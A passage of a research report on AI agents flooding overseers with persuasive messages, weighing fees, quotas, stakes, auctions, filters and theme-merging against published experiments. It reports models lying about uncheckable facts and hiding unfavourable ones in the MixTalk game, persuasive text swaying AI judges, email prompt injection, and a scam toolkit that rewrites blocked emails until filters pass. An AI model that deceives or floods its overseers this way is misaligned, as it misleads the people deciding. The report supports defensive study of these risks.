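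Academic publishing comes closer to persuasion flooding, since AI has made papers much easier to write. IJCAI-ECAI's *Primary Paper Initiative* (2025) introduced a $100 fee for each paper submitted to the 2026 edition of a large AI conference, to support reviewers. A paper is free if none of its authors appears on any other submission. A laboratory that submits 20 papers with the same senior author on each therefore owes $2,000. A student who submits one paper alone pays nothing, but the fee applies if the student's supervisor is a coauthor and also appears on another submission.

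The conference said the fee was meant to encourage quality over quantity and promised to assess the results. Until it does, the scheme is an example of how to design a charge, not evidence that charging works. Even if the fee works for papers, it might not work for messages, because $100 is little compared with the months of work in a serious paper but 20 times what the student's question to the foundation is worth.

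Many academic journals already charge authors to submit papers. In July 2026, Fourie found that 113 of the 500 highest-ranked economics journals that accept unsolicited papers charged a submission fee, typically about $143. Among the top 50 journals, 68% charged one, compared with 2% of the bottom 50. Fourie cites research in accounting and finance which found that such fees narrowed the choices of authors with fewer resources.

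A fee can also divert messages to other recipients. In Fourie's simplest model, authors can try up to five journals. If half try again after each rejection, each paper is submitted an average of 1.94 times. If all try again, the average is five. A fee at one journal reduces the total only if some authors give up, stop sooner or move to journals that need fewer reviews per paper. Similarly, an agent looking for grants could respond to one foundation's fee by writing to another, at almost no extra cost.

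### Waivers

The tribunal scheme reduced fees for people with little money. The government had expected 24% of claimants to pay nothing and another 53% to pay a reduced fee. By 2016 only about 29% were getting any reduction. The government could also waive the fee in exceptional circumstances, and did so 31 times in a year with 86,130 individual claims.

When a fee is small, applying for a waiver may be more trouble than paying it. APPAM, an American association of policy researchers, charges non-members $100 to submit to its journal, or $40 for students who send a copy of their student card. Anyone who wants a hardship waiver has to write to the association. Having to write in is reasonable for a journal article but absurd for a one-line question to a grants officer. Waiver requests would also be messages that somebody has to read, so a flooder could send 1,000 of those instead.

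Management Science's *Submission Fee FAQ* (2025) describes a simpler arrangement. The journal began charging $79 in August 2025, mainly to fund checks that other researchers can reproduce its results. Authors who cannot pay select an option when they submit, without having to give a reason. This option would let the nurse through with almost no trouble, but also any agent willing to select it, so it works only where senders are honest or have a reputation to lose.

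The foundation might instead waive the charge for anyone reporting a hazard. But senders who flood the foundation with pitches would soon label them as warnings. Somebody would then have to read each message to check, which is the work the charge was meant to reduce.

Waivers also affect what other authors pay. Fourie points out that a discount brings in more submissions, so a journal must charge more to authors who do not qualify if it wants to keep its workload the same. Letting authors pay later helps those who are short of cash without changing who finds it worthwhile to submit, as long as the journal can collect the debt. Refunding the fee later does not help them, because they need the money at the start. Charging only authors whose papers are accepted spares the rest, but then even a paper with little chance of acceptance costs nothing to send.

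### Approved lists

Management Science charges no fee when the submitting author belongs to INFORMS, the society that publishes it. An outsider would pay $7,900 to submit 100 papers, while a member would pay only the membership fee. If a messaging charge exempted approved senders in the same way, a flooder would need only one approved sender to send messages for free.

Lists also favour people the overseer already knows. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) reports that ICLR, another large AI conference, expected more than 60,000 submissions for 2027 and put a special limit on authors who had never published at a major venue, because those authors usually cannot help with reviewing. But newcomers are the least able to get heard in other ways. The nurse and the student would both be newcomers to the foundation.

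### Equal budgets that nobody can sell

An overseer can avoid charging money by giving every person the same small number of messages. Several publishers now limit papers this way. *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (Lawford, 2026) reports that arXiv, the main online archive for research papers in physics and computing, began limiting each submitter to two papers a month in October 2026. JPART (2026), a journal of public administration, introduced a cap in July after a surge in submissions that it attributed largely to generative AI. From 2027 it will accept three papers a year from each author.

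Lawford's argument for such limits is that they make authors choose. Suppose an author has *M* papers, each with a value spread evenly between 0 and 1, and may submit *K* of them. An author who can rank the papers correctly submits the best *K*, and their average value is

1 − (*K* + 1) / (2(*M* + 1)).

If each author can submit two papers, the average is 0.86 for an author with ten papers and 0.99 for one with 100. If AI lets authors write more papers, reviewers will have the same workload and may get better papers.

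A fee can also make authors choose which papers to submit, and it works better than a quota when a dollar matters equally to everyone. Suppose 100 authors have ten papers each and there is room to review 200. A fee set to fill those places brings in papers with an average value of 0.90, against 0.86 under the quota, because authors with several good papers can submit them all. But if a dollar matters twice as much to half of the authors, the fee that fills the same 200 places stops that half from submitting anything. The other half submit about four papers each, and the average value drops to 0.80.

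This advantage depends on authors knowing which of their papers are best. Lawford cites a survey in which the median author put a paper's chance of acceptance at 70%, when about 25% of papers were accepted. Authors were better at comparing their own papers. At another AI conference, their rankings predicted later citations more accurately than reviewers' scores did.

It also depends on authors gaining most from the papers most useful to readers. That is a fair assumption for research but a bad one for an agent trying to win a grant. An agent limited to three messages would send the three most persuasive. The quota would stop it from wearing the grant officer down with many messages but would not make its messages more honest.

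An equal budget is much better for the nurse than a fee, because a warning is free as long as the nurse has a message to spare. An AI agent that shares its operator's three messages is worse off, because the operator may want all three for its own business.

The ban on selling is essential. If people could sell their allowances, the agent would offer the student $50 for a message, and the student would accept. The nurse could also earn $50 by selling a message instead of sending it. A budget that everyone receives for free would then favour wealthy senders almost as much as an auction does.

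A flooder can still exploit equal budgets by using duplicate identities or by paying people to send messages under their own names. Journals that limit submissions have a similar problem, because co-authors can take turns as the official submitter. Counting each paper in full against every author's limit prevents this but discourages people from working together. A limit per person also doesn't cap the total number of messages. If 1,000 applicants each use an agent to send three messages, the officer still gets 3,000.

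California Management Review, a business journal, added submission fees in September 2026 after finding that its caps were not enough. Lawford thinks it may have some merit to combine a fee, which discourages marginal submissions, with a cap on what any one author can send. The foundation might do better to give each person a few free messages a month, then charge an increasing amount for each further message. The student and the nurse would pay nothing, but a flooder would also pay nothing for the first few messages under every name it could obtain.

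## What do experiments with AI agents that pay to speak show?

The evidence so far comes mostly from people, spammers and trading bots, but researchers have recently begun to simulate AI agents that pay before other agents read their messages. The simulation closest to persuasion flooding is in *The Inbox as a Coordination Primitive for LLM Agent Societies* (Sreedhar, Chari and colleagues, 2026), which comes mainly from the MIT Media Lab. It had up to 16,000 agents, which could reach each other only through inboxes and could attach a refundable stake to a message.

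### Stakes in a simulated inbox

A language model can use only the text in its context, which has a limited size. In many systems, each message goes straight into the recipient's context, and the oldest text drops out when there is no more room. Sreedhar and colleagues kept messages in a queue outside the context instead. Each recipient had a reading budget and a rule for choosing what to read:

- **First come, first read:** take messages in order of arrival.
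- **Newest first:** start with the latest message.
- **Batches:** wait several steps, then clear the queue.
- **Folders:** sort messages by category and ignore junk.
- **Closest match:** prefer messages that resemble the recipient's published interests.
- **Agent chooses:** let a language model pick from one line about each message.
- **Staked mail first:** read messages that carry a deposit before any others.

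The sender got the stake back if the recipient read and answered the message, and otherwise lost it. An attention bond instead lets the recipient decide whether to refund the sender. Under the simulation's rule, a sender would presumably get the stake back for a useless message that receives a polite refusal, but would lose it for a good message that nobody has time to read.

In the main test, 24 agents shared a private interest, and another agent had to find ten of them before its request expired. Unwanted messages filled the inboxes, so agents that read in order of arrival never got to the request. When agents read staked messages first, the request reached about 60% of the 24, if the requester had a directory of topics or a matching service to tell it whom to contact. The result was about the same with 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 agents.

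Order of arrival scored zero because the researchers deliberately chose enough unwanted traffic to overwhelm that rule. The comparison shows that a stake can get requests through a flood that would otherwise block them, but not how often real floods are that bad.

Finding 60% of 24 agents means finding about 14, more than the ten required, yet groups formed in only about half of the simulated societies. If each of the 24 had decided independently, with a 60% chance of joining, at least ten would have joined about 98% of the time. Groups probably formed less often because the simulation, to save money, gave the same answer to all agents with identical information. A run with 16,000 agents called the language model only 6 to 23 times, so it contained far fewer separate judgments than agents, and one wrong answer could remove a whole block of agents at once.

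### When the reading budget is small

In another test, an agent received 32 messages but needed only one of them. That message and eight others carried stakes. The table shows how often the agent read the message it needed, in 100 trials for each combination.

| Reading rule | Reads 4 of 32 | Reads 8 of 32 | Reads 16 of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest first | 9% | 21% | 53% |
| Closest match | 49% | 53% | 81% |
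| Staked mail first | 39% | 92% | 100% |
| Agent chooses | 77% | 79% | 96% |

The results in the row for staked mail are close to what chance would produce. Nine messages carried stakes, so an agent that read four of them at random would find the right one 44% of the time, and one that read eight would find it 89% of the time. Staking cut the number of messages from 32 to nine but did not make it easier to choose among the nine. Paid messages can therefore displace each other just as free ones do. If 80 paid pitches compete with 40 paid honest messages for the foundation's 60 reading slots, the student still has only a 50% chance of being read.

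Letting a model choose which messages to read worked best with a very small budget, but choosing four messages and answering took 1,177 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), while reading all 32 took only 740. The messages must have been very short. Choosing from summaries would save an overseer effort only if the full messages were much longer than the summaries. Reading 16 messages, starting with the staked ones, took 371 tokens and led to the right answer 98% of the time, compared with 93% for reading everything, though that difference could be chance.

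A weaker model can be more accurate when it reads fewer messages, even if all of them fit in its context. Adding 32 messages to the context reduced the accuracy of GPT-5.4 mini from 93% to 77%, although there was no comparable drop for larger models. Selecting eight of the messages recovered much of the lost accuracy at less than half the cost.

Recipients can also forget what they have read. Sreedhar and colleagues had an agent arrange 20 meetings at once with too little memory for all the replies. When it forgot the oldest replies first, 97% of the time it proposed a slot that somebody had already rejected. That rate fell to 80% when the agent kept whole conversations, and to 58% when it chose which conversations to keep. With enough memory for all the replies, it was about 11%. A flood of messages might similarly push earlier evidence out of an AI overseer's memory. A stake would help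 only by reducing the number of messages that reach the overseer.

### What an attacker can do with a larger stake

The researchers also tested unwanted messages that carried stakes. An attacker that staked half the required amount gained no priority. When it staked the full amount, the rule had the same effect as reading messages in order of arrival. When it staked twice the amount, recipients read none of the genuine requests.

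An attacker who could afford the normal stake on every message might have little need to double it, because in the heavy traffic of the main test, the foundation found nobody when it read messages in order of arrival. The foundation could remove the advantage of doubling by treating every message with the required stake alike, but it would still have to cope with attackers who match the stake.

These experiments measured what an attacker gains from a given stake, but not whether having to put up a stake deters attackers. The researchers set the attacker's stake themselves, so no agent had to decide whether the attack was worth the money. Suppose the foundation asks for a $10 deposit and gives priority to larger ones. The agent seeking the $100,000 grant could put $20 on each of 60 messages, $1,200 in all, and take up the staff's whole day. If the staff answer every message, even with a refusal,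 the agent gets the money back. Tying up $1,200 for a week at 10% a year costs about $2.30. If the staff keep all the deposits, the agent has paid $1,200 for a 9% chance of the grant, which is still a good bargain.

Refunding the fee for every answered message is too generous for an overseer that faces agents trying to persuade it. The rule suits the simulation's honest agents, who need a reply more than they need to know whether their message was welcome.

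The attacker also never learned, all the rules stayed fixed, and nobody wrote messages designed to manipulate the model that chose what to read. The main results come from one company's models and two kinds of task, scheduling meetings and forming groups.

### When only some inboxes ask for a stake

Sreedhar and colleagues ran another test on a real network of email contacts with 1,005 members. A requester could write directly to the agents that seemed to match, or ask a few contacts to pass the request along. Only genuine requests carried stakes, so an inbox that read staked mail first never missed one. They varied the share of inboxes that used this rule, while the rest read mail in order of arrival. The table shows how many suitable agents were found, as a percentage of the number found when every inbox used the rule.

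| Inboxes that read staked mail first | Direct search | Forwarded search |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 22% | 1% |
| 50% | 42% | 5% |
| 75% | 73% | 28% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

Forwarding does so badly because every inbox on the way has to let the request through. A successful request passed through 3.7 inboxes on average. If half of all inboxes use the rule, the chance that 3.7 in a row do is 0.5^3.7, or about 8%, which is close to the 5% in the simulation. Forwarded search lost less in a network of 50 agents, where the paths were shorter, and kept 26% when half the inboxes used the rule.

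A grants officer who hears from strangers directly can ask for stakes even if no one else does. But if a student's question first goes through a university's AI assistant and then the foundation's reception desk, a stake that only the officer recognises won't help it get through those earlier queues.

### Bidding to speak within a team

In the inbox simulation, every stake was a fixed amount. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Communication*, had agents bid for the right to speak. Their system is called DALA, short for Dynamic Auction-based Language Agent, and it works in rounds:

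1. Each agent drafts a message.
2. A neural network predicts how much each draft would help the team. The system compares the prediction with the average for that round and divides the result by the message's length in tokens. This is the agent's bid. A draft that scores no better than average gets a bid of zero.
3. An auctioneer picks the set of messages with the highest total bids that fits within the round's token budget.
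4. Each winner pays for what its message cost the others. The payment is the total of the bids that could have won without it, minus the total of the other winning bids.
5. The winning messages go to the team, and their tokens come off the remaining budget.

Suppose there is room for 100 tokens. Message A has 60 tokens and a bid of 5, B has 50 tokens and a bid of 4, and C has 40 tokens and a bid of 3. A and B together are too long. A and C fit exactly, and they win because their bids total 8, while B and C's total 7. Without A, B and C would have won with a total of 7. With A, the only other winner is C, with a bid of 3, so A's sender pays the difference of 4. C's sender pays nothing, because B would not fit beside A even without C.

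This is a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payment, under which no bidder can gain by misstating what winning is worth to it. In DALA, the payment is only a deduction from an agent's score during training. The rest of the score depends on the whole team's progress.

Long messages are penalised twice, because length lowers the bid and uses up the budget. A flat fee per message does not penalise length.

Fan and colleagues tested DALA on seven sets of problems in general knowledge, mathematics and programming. They divided the necessary facts among the agents so that none could solve a problem alone. All the agents used a version of GPT-4 from November 2023. DALA's reduction in token use was more impressive than its gain in accuracy. On GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, DALA got 96.2% right and used about 6.2 million tokens, while four other multi-agent systems got between 88.2% and 95.8%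 right and used 7.5 million to 26 million tokens. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, DALA scored 84.3%, only 0.4 points above the next-best multi-agent system, but used less than half as many tokens. On the programming problems, it scored 91.2%, against 90.3% for the same rival.

The size of the budget changed how the agents spoke. DALA gives each agent four predefined options: a full text, a summary, a few keywords, or silence. The value per token determines which one the agent uses.

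| Form of message on MMLU | Budget of 100,000 tokens | Budget of 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 2–7% | 31–49% |
| Summary | 16–28% | 39–42% |
| Keywords | 30–49% | 9–21% |
| Silence | 33–40% | 3–6% |

The ranges cover four groups of subjects. Keywords were most common in science and engineering, where a teammate may need only a formula or a number. The agents' habits were partly built in, because the system set fixed thresholds for moving from one form to the next. The very low rates of silence are also hard to reconcile with the bidding formula. In any group, at least one draft normally scores below the average and should bid zero, so a silence rate of only 3% would require teams of more than 30 agents.

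The most useful evidence on charging comes from versions of DALA with one part removed or replaced. When Fan and colleagues removed the payment from the agents' training score, average token use nearly doubled, from 3.2 million to 6.2 million, and accuracy fell by 6.8 points on MMLU and 7.9 on GSM8K. Accuracy fell even further, by 8.6 and 9.8 points, when they kept the payment but replaced the learned bids with a crude rule, such as bidding by length. An auction of speaking time seems to help only if the bids are a good guide to which messages are useful.

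Teammates can supply that information because they share a goal. An agent in DALA gains when the team solves the problem, so a message valuable to the agent is also valuable to its readers. The agent seeking the $100,000 grant has no such reason to stay quiet, and even a truthful bid would show only how much the applicant wants the money.

### Bidding for faster answers

Companies that run language models have a related problem when more requests arrive than their computers can handle at once. In *Inference Auctions*, Harris, Prasad and colleagues (2026) designed a system in which users bid to have their requests processed sooner, again with Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments. The system keeps requests that begin with the same text together, because the computer can reuse work between them, and uses the bids to choose which group goes first.

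In tests on a working server, the auction raised the total value of the service to users by 12% to 18.6% compared with an order that ignored bids. The gain reached 100% when requests in the same group also tended to have similar values. The researchers used artificial values, assumed that everyone bid honestly, and left collusion among users for later work.

One experiment used an agent that bids for a user from a fixed budget. It lowers all its bids when it has been spending too fast and raises them when it has money to spare. When many users relied on such agents, total value fell by about 10% on average. An urgent request from a user who is short of money can end up behind a trivial one from a user who isn't. A grants officer who sold reading slots to agents with budgets would face the same distortion, on top of the usual advantage of wealthy senders.

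In this auction, though, nobody is trying to change anyone's mind. The computer processes each request the same way, whatever its sender paid, and even the last request gets an answer. The experiment suggests that software can run such auctions quickly enough to be practical, but it did not test them on messages meant to persuade.

### Paying for claims and losing if caught

*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) describes MixTalk, a game in which senders have a reason to mislead. One AI agent plays a job applicant, a patient making an insurance claim or someone selling a used car. It knows the true values of 12 or 24 facts about itself or the car, each on a scale from 0 to 4. It can make claims about any number of them, at a cost per claim, and add a short statement.

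The receiving agent can check only half of the facts. It has a budget of two to eight checks, and each check has a cost. It then estimates all the facts. The sender scores points when the receiver gets some facts right and when the receiver overestimates others. If a fully reliable check contradicts any claim, the sender's score for persuasion falls to zero, but the sender still pays for its claims.

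Five models played each other as both sender and receiver in 30 versions of the game. The best senders tended to be poor receivers. Kimi K2 Thinking and Grok 4.1 Fast tied as the best senders, averaging 0.52 points, but Kimi averaged only 0.38 as a receiver. Gemini 3 Flash was the weakest sender at 0.45 and nearly the best receiver at 0.55. GPT-4.1 mini averaged −0.09 as a receiver, mostly because it spent so much on checking. An overseer should therefore not assume that a model that writes persuasive messages well will also judge them well.

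Some models still lied despite the threat of losing everything. Mahmud and colleagues scored falsehoods by their size and the importance of the fact. With 12 facts, Grok and Kimi each scored 0.20 for false claims about facts that the receiver could check, while GPT-4.1 mini told no such lies. Most of the models that lied did so more about facts that nobody could check. Grok scored 0.38 for those with 12 facts. With 24 facts, it scored 0.41 for uncheckable facts and 0.09 for checkable ones.

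A little algebra shows how strong the deterrent is. Let *a* be what an honest message would earn, *b* what a lie would earn if nobody caught it, and *q* the chance of getting caught. The sender pays for the claim either way, so lying is worthwhile if

(1 − *q*) × *b* > *a*.

If the receiver picks three of six checkable claims at random and the checks are reliable, *q* is one half. A single lie must then more than double the sender's score to be worth telling. In practice, some checks were unreliable, and a clever sender could guess which claims the receiver would check. Grok lied about as much as Kimi in the smaller game, but receivers caught Grok far less often.

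The threat of losing the prize is weakest against a sender with no honest case. An applicant whose project is hopeless earns almost nothing by telling the truth, so *a* is close to zero and any lie that might go undetected is worth trying. A stake could help deter this applicant, because a liar who was caught would also lose money. With *a* at zero and an even chance of getting caught, a lie worth $200 would stop being profitable once the stake reached $200. Honest senders could risk that stake more comfortably than a stake that depended on an officer's opinion, as long as the checks were accurate and the sender could spare the money.

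Mahmud and colleagues also ran two altered versions of the game, with Grok as the sender and GPT-5 mini as the receiver. When claims were free and the receiver could not check them, lies and exaggeration rose sharply. When the receiver automatically saw the truth about every fact the sender mentioned, lying almost disappeared, but the sender left out unfavourable facts instead. The first version removed both the price and the checks, so we cannot separate their effects. A price per claim seems a weak defence against lying because true and false claims cost the same, and the price may even encourage senders to leave things out.

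Better checking helped more directly. The researchers worked out which claims the most successful receivers tended to check and added advice based on this to Grok's instructions. In the larger game, Grok's average score as a receiver rose by 6.5%, mainly because it spent less on checks.

### Limits on length in debates

A word limit is the simplest way to restrict how much an agent can say. Researchers often use one in AI debates, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person or another AI system picks the winner. But few have varied the limit to measure its effect.

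Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, varied the limit on message length from 30 to 300 words. One agent explained the true answer to a question in a neutral tone, while another argued forcefully for a false one. Both had the same limit, and neither could reply to the other. A third copy of the same model then chose an answer and said how confident it was.

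For most of the five models, confident mistakes were rarest at 90 to 120 words. Above that, Mistral 7B made more mistakes again, two others had got somewhat worse by 300 words, and Phi-4 stayed fairly steady. Agarwal and Khanna suggest that very short answers leave out details a judge needs, while long ones leave more room for emotive language. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, and the models were small by current standards. The result is still a reason not to make a limit as tight as possible, because allowing only 30 words per message may make honest messages harder to recognise.

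Experiments with equal limits also can't show what happens when one side says more. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to judge AI debates about detective stories with known culprits. In some debates, one side's arguments were longer and included an additional supporting reason. This moved verdicts towards that side by an estimated 11.1 percentage points, but the true effect could be anywhere from slightly negative to 22 points. Across this tactic and three others, which included using jargon and bad logic, the average shift was 8.6 points, a more certain estimate. The study used only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the effect might be smaller in debates not selected this way.

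The people in this experiment were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the true culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. If speaking order caused the difference, an overseer who sold the first place in the queue would also be selling an advantage in the argument. But the evidence that order caused it is weak. There were only four stories, and the sides spoke in the same order in every debate about a given story, so the difference may have arisen because some culprits were easier to identify.

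People's judgment can improve when debaters have a fixed word limit. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), debaters could use no more than 100 words in each of three turns. People's accuracy on unfamiliar scientific topics rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. Hearing from a single AI expert who argued for one answer did not help. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall could be chance. The study never varied the word limit, so the improvement may have come entirely from hearing both sides.

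Some of the trouble AI judges have with length may be fixable without a limit. In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025), models given only basic instructions did worse at ranking longer arguments, but worked examples and step-by-step reasoning reduced the problem. None of these debate experiments charged by the word. DALA comes closest, but its agents were on the same side.

### The missing experiment

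The agents that paid in these experiments mostly cooperated or followed fixed rules, and all of the money was simulated. MixTalk's senders had reasons to deceive, but each sent a single message to another AI system. The human judges in the debate experiments heard from agents that paid nothing to speak. Researchers do not yet seem to have combined persuaders that learn from experience, enough real money to matter to an operator, and human overseers making a real decision.

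This leaves a large gap in the case for stakes, which relies on the overseer keeping unwanted senders' deposits much more often than the student's. An officer might keep 90% of the deposits on unwanted messages in the first week. But an agent that sees which messages earn refunds can copy them, so by the tenth week the officer might keep only 50% or 20%. None of these experiments measured how quickly that share would fall.

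A trial could give agents a real budget and a reward for changing an overseer's decision, and let them rewrite their messages after every refusal. Some overseers would receive messages for free, some would charge a fee and others would require a stake. The researchers would also need to send honest messages from people with little to gain, like the student and the nurse, and count how many the overseers read. The trial would have to run long enough for the agents to learn what gets a refund.

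## Would filtering and merging messages do the job without charges?

Charges reduce how much agents send, but an overseer could instead get help reading it. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, collected 84 cases from 11 countries in which officials or other credible sources linked AI to a surge in demand for a public service, such as a court or a complaints office. They divide the possible responses into suppressing demand, for example with fees or rate limits, and adding capacity, for example with more staff or AI. They say precedent suggests that either approach would stop most floods. Fees are among the quickest responses to introduce, but they often make access less equal. Rate limits do little when messages get longer rather than more numerous.

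### What AI reading costs

Suppose the foundation receives 1,000 messages of 500 tokens each. Puter's *Claude API Pricing* gives a rule of thumb that a token is about three-quarters of an English word, so each message has about 375 words. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million input tokens for one of the strongest public models. At that price, reading all 500,000 tokens would cost $4. Writing a 50-token verdict on each message would add $2, because output tokens cost $40 per million. At the list prices in Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 could read the messages and write the verdicts for 75 cents.

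A person who spends ten minutes on each message needs 167 hours, which costs $5,000 at $30 an hour. If anything, that wage is low. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* values 75,000 days of staff time at £20 million, or about £267 a day.

| Reader | Cost of 1,000 messages | Cost per message |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $0.75 | 0.08 cents |
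| Claude Fable 5.2 | $6 | 0.6 cents |
| Person, one minute each | $500 | 50 cents |
| Person, ten minutes each | $5,000 | $5 |

If an AI system reads the messages, a charge that covers the cost of reading is less than a cent, and an iLands agent with 23 cents a day could pay it 38 times. The cost of reading is therefore a weak reason to charge when an AI system makes the decision itself, although volume might still sway its judgement.

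The case for charging is much stronger when the grants officer has to decide. The officer can read only 60 messages, even if an AI system chooses which ones. If 200 messages deserve attention, 140 have to wait.

The government's figures show a similar division of costs. Its AI tool, Consult, sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, for £240. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results, which cost nearly £800 at a rate of £267 per seven-and-a-half-hour day.

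### Filtering

The simplest way to use an AI reader is to have it hide unwanted messages. Suppose 40 honest messages and 960 flooding ones arrive, and the staff read 60 at random from those the filter lets through. In the table, the filter is equally accurate on both kinds.

| Filter's accuracy | Honest messages let through | Flooding messages let through | Chance that staff read a given honest message | Same chance if the flood grows tenfold |
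|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 40 | 960 | 6% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 28 | 288 | 13% | 1% |
| 90% | 36 | 96 | 41% | 5% |
| 95% | 38 | 48 | 66% | 11% |
| 99% | 40 | 10 | 99% | 44% |

A good filter helps the student more than most of the charges do, and she pays nothing. But it gives the flooder no reason to stop. If sending is free, the flooder can make up for a filter that blocks 90% of messages by sending ten times as many.

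A small fee would work much better alongside a filter than alone. If a filter blocks 99% of a flooder's messages and makes its mistakes at random, the flooder has to send 100 messages on average to get one through. With a 10-cent fee, the flooder then pays $10 for each message the officer sees, while the student still pays about 10 cents.

Real filters may not be that accurate. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) reports 94% accuracy for a phishing filter, with an F1 score of 84%. F1 combines the share of phishing emails the filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. If the filter's misses and false alarms were equal in number, it would miss about one phishing email in six. Phishing should also be easier to recognise than persuasion, because it often contains a fake link or a false sender, while an agent's pitch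 may contain neither.

AI-written text makes filtering harder. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) cites research in which common filters, including Gmail's, became substantially less accurate after a language model rephrased the phishing emails. In *Robots Are Ruining My Inbox* (Kafasis, 2026), a software developer who pays for spam filtering describes getting dozens of unwanted AI-written pitches a day, whereas until recently nearly everything that got through was legitimate. Heer (2026), in *Robots Are Ruining My Inbox, Too*, reports the same problem and wishes email had come with digital postage from the start.

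These are two people's experiences, not measurements. An aggressive filter could also block useful messages. In *Reader Mail*, Tanna (2026) complains of similar pitches but values some messages from strangers, including tips about useful free software.

An AI system that reads email for meaning might do better than a traditional filter, but a lot depends on its instructions. The 2026 paper *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* tested AI email agents under many different instructions. Some instructions, which the researchers had optimised to cause failures, made the agents fail more than 97% of the time. People fall for roughly 9% to 20% of simulated phishing emails.

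Flooders can also learn what gets through. *New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a criminal toolkit that tests emails against spam filters and rewrites the blocked ones until they pass. The flooder then no longer relies on the filter making random mistakes, and may need one message instead of 100. A fee on each attempt would discourage this trial and error, but not if the flooder can test messages on their own copy of the filter.

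### When a message persuades the filter

Arguments can also mislead a filter that is able to interpret them. Some senders give the AI reader instructions instead of arguments, a technique called prompt injection. In four weeks, Microsoft's security software caught almost 10,000 emails containing prompt injection attempts, according to Touil's *Microsoft: 10,000 Email Prompt Injections in Four Weeks* (2026).

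Ordinary persuasion works too. In *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025), all 14 AI judges tended to score wrong answers to mathematics problems higher when the answers included persuasive language. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) examines how an AI advocate's arguments sway models that make legal decisions. Some of that influence may be reasonable, since an advocate can raise a point that the judge missed.

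Instructing a filter to detect flattery or false urgency may not help much. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) compared 41 ways of writing a misleading explanation for models that judge answers about images. The amount of persuasive rhetoric in an explanation did not predict how badly it misled the models.

A stake has the same weakness if a flooder can persuade whoever decides on refunds. A filter that sorts messages by type, such as questions, warnings and pitches, is safer than one that decides which applicant makes the best case.

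The nurse with the warning about the broken refrigerator would much prefer a filter to a fee. But if the nurse's warning is the one in 20 that a 95% filter wrongly hides, neither the nurse nor the officer will know. Staff could read a random sample of hidden messages, but the filter in the table hides 912 flooding messages a day and only two honest ones, so a daily sample of 20 would turn up an honest message about once every three weeks.

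### Merging

Merging means grouping messages that make the same point and showing the officer one entry for each group. If the 960 flooding messages use eight arguments and the 40 honest ones make 35 different points, the officer reads 43 entries instead of 1,000 messages. The flooder then gains nothing by repeating an argument, even if sending is free.

British government departments already use AI to group responses to public consultations. A tool called Consult produces a list of themes, staff edit the list, and the tool then assigns themes to every response. *Consult Evaluation* (2025), by the Incubator for AI, the government team that built the tool, covers a consultation on disability benefits in which 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses. A single reviewer checking the tool's choice of themes for a response left it unchanged 73% of the time. Two reviewers checking the same response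 chose identical themes 65% of the time.

The reviewers saw the tool's answer before giving their own, and half of them took 19 seconds or less per response, so some of the agreement may have come from people accepting what was on the screen. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) gives an idea of how much this could matter, because it tested a similar tool both with people who edited its work and with people who worked separately. When people edited its work, the tool had found 90% of the themes on their final list, and its assignment of themes to responses had an F1 score of 0.93. The figures were about 75% and 0.75 when people worked separately. The two tests used different consultations, so deference may not explain the whole gap.

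The department concluded that people should keep reviewing the list of themes. The tool looks for rare themes as well as common ones, but a theme missing from the list could easily be one that only the nurse had raised.

Organised campaigns may be harder to sort. Incubator for AI also tested Consult on responses sent through a campaign website. Consult's F1 scores against two human reviewers were 0.46 and 0.42, and the reviewers scored only about 0.48 against each other. In a second round, with one reviewer per response, Consult scored 0.86. The evaluation contains no explanation for the jump, which may be due more to the reviewers or a revised list of themes than to the tool.

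#### Deciding what counts as the same argument

Rewording a message shouldn't defeat a system that groups messages by meaning, but people disagree about which arguments are the same. In *Argument Collapse* (2026), two people judged how much the arguments in each of 100 pairs overlapped. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.61 with four categories and 0.80 with broader ones.

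AI models disagree even more about how to divide a debate into themes. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,260 public comments on a US rule about which foods shops must stock if they accept food stamps. The models were 93% to 96% accurate at identifying whether a comment supported the rule. But one model sorted the comments into an average of 137 themes, and another into 237. When the researchers gave the models an expert's list of 17 categories, the deepest disagreements disappeared because, according to Najera and colleagues, the list hid them.

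Broad groups save the officer time but can hide a warning. If the nurse complains about waiting times and also mentions the refrigerator, the software might add the message to 30 others about waiting times. Splitting messages into separate points first should help. *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026) tried this on contributions to a French citizen consultation. An AI judge preferred the groups made from separate points in 77% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the subject.

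Narrow groups protect the nurse but reward a flooder who varies their arguments. *Argument Collapse* found that AI-written essays tend to draw on a narrower range of arguments than human ones, which would make a careless flood easy to merge. But a flooder can ask for 200 different arguments, and some will probably be different enough to get their own entries. Merging also collects the flooder's best points into a tidy list, which could itself be persuasive.

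#### When numbers should count

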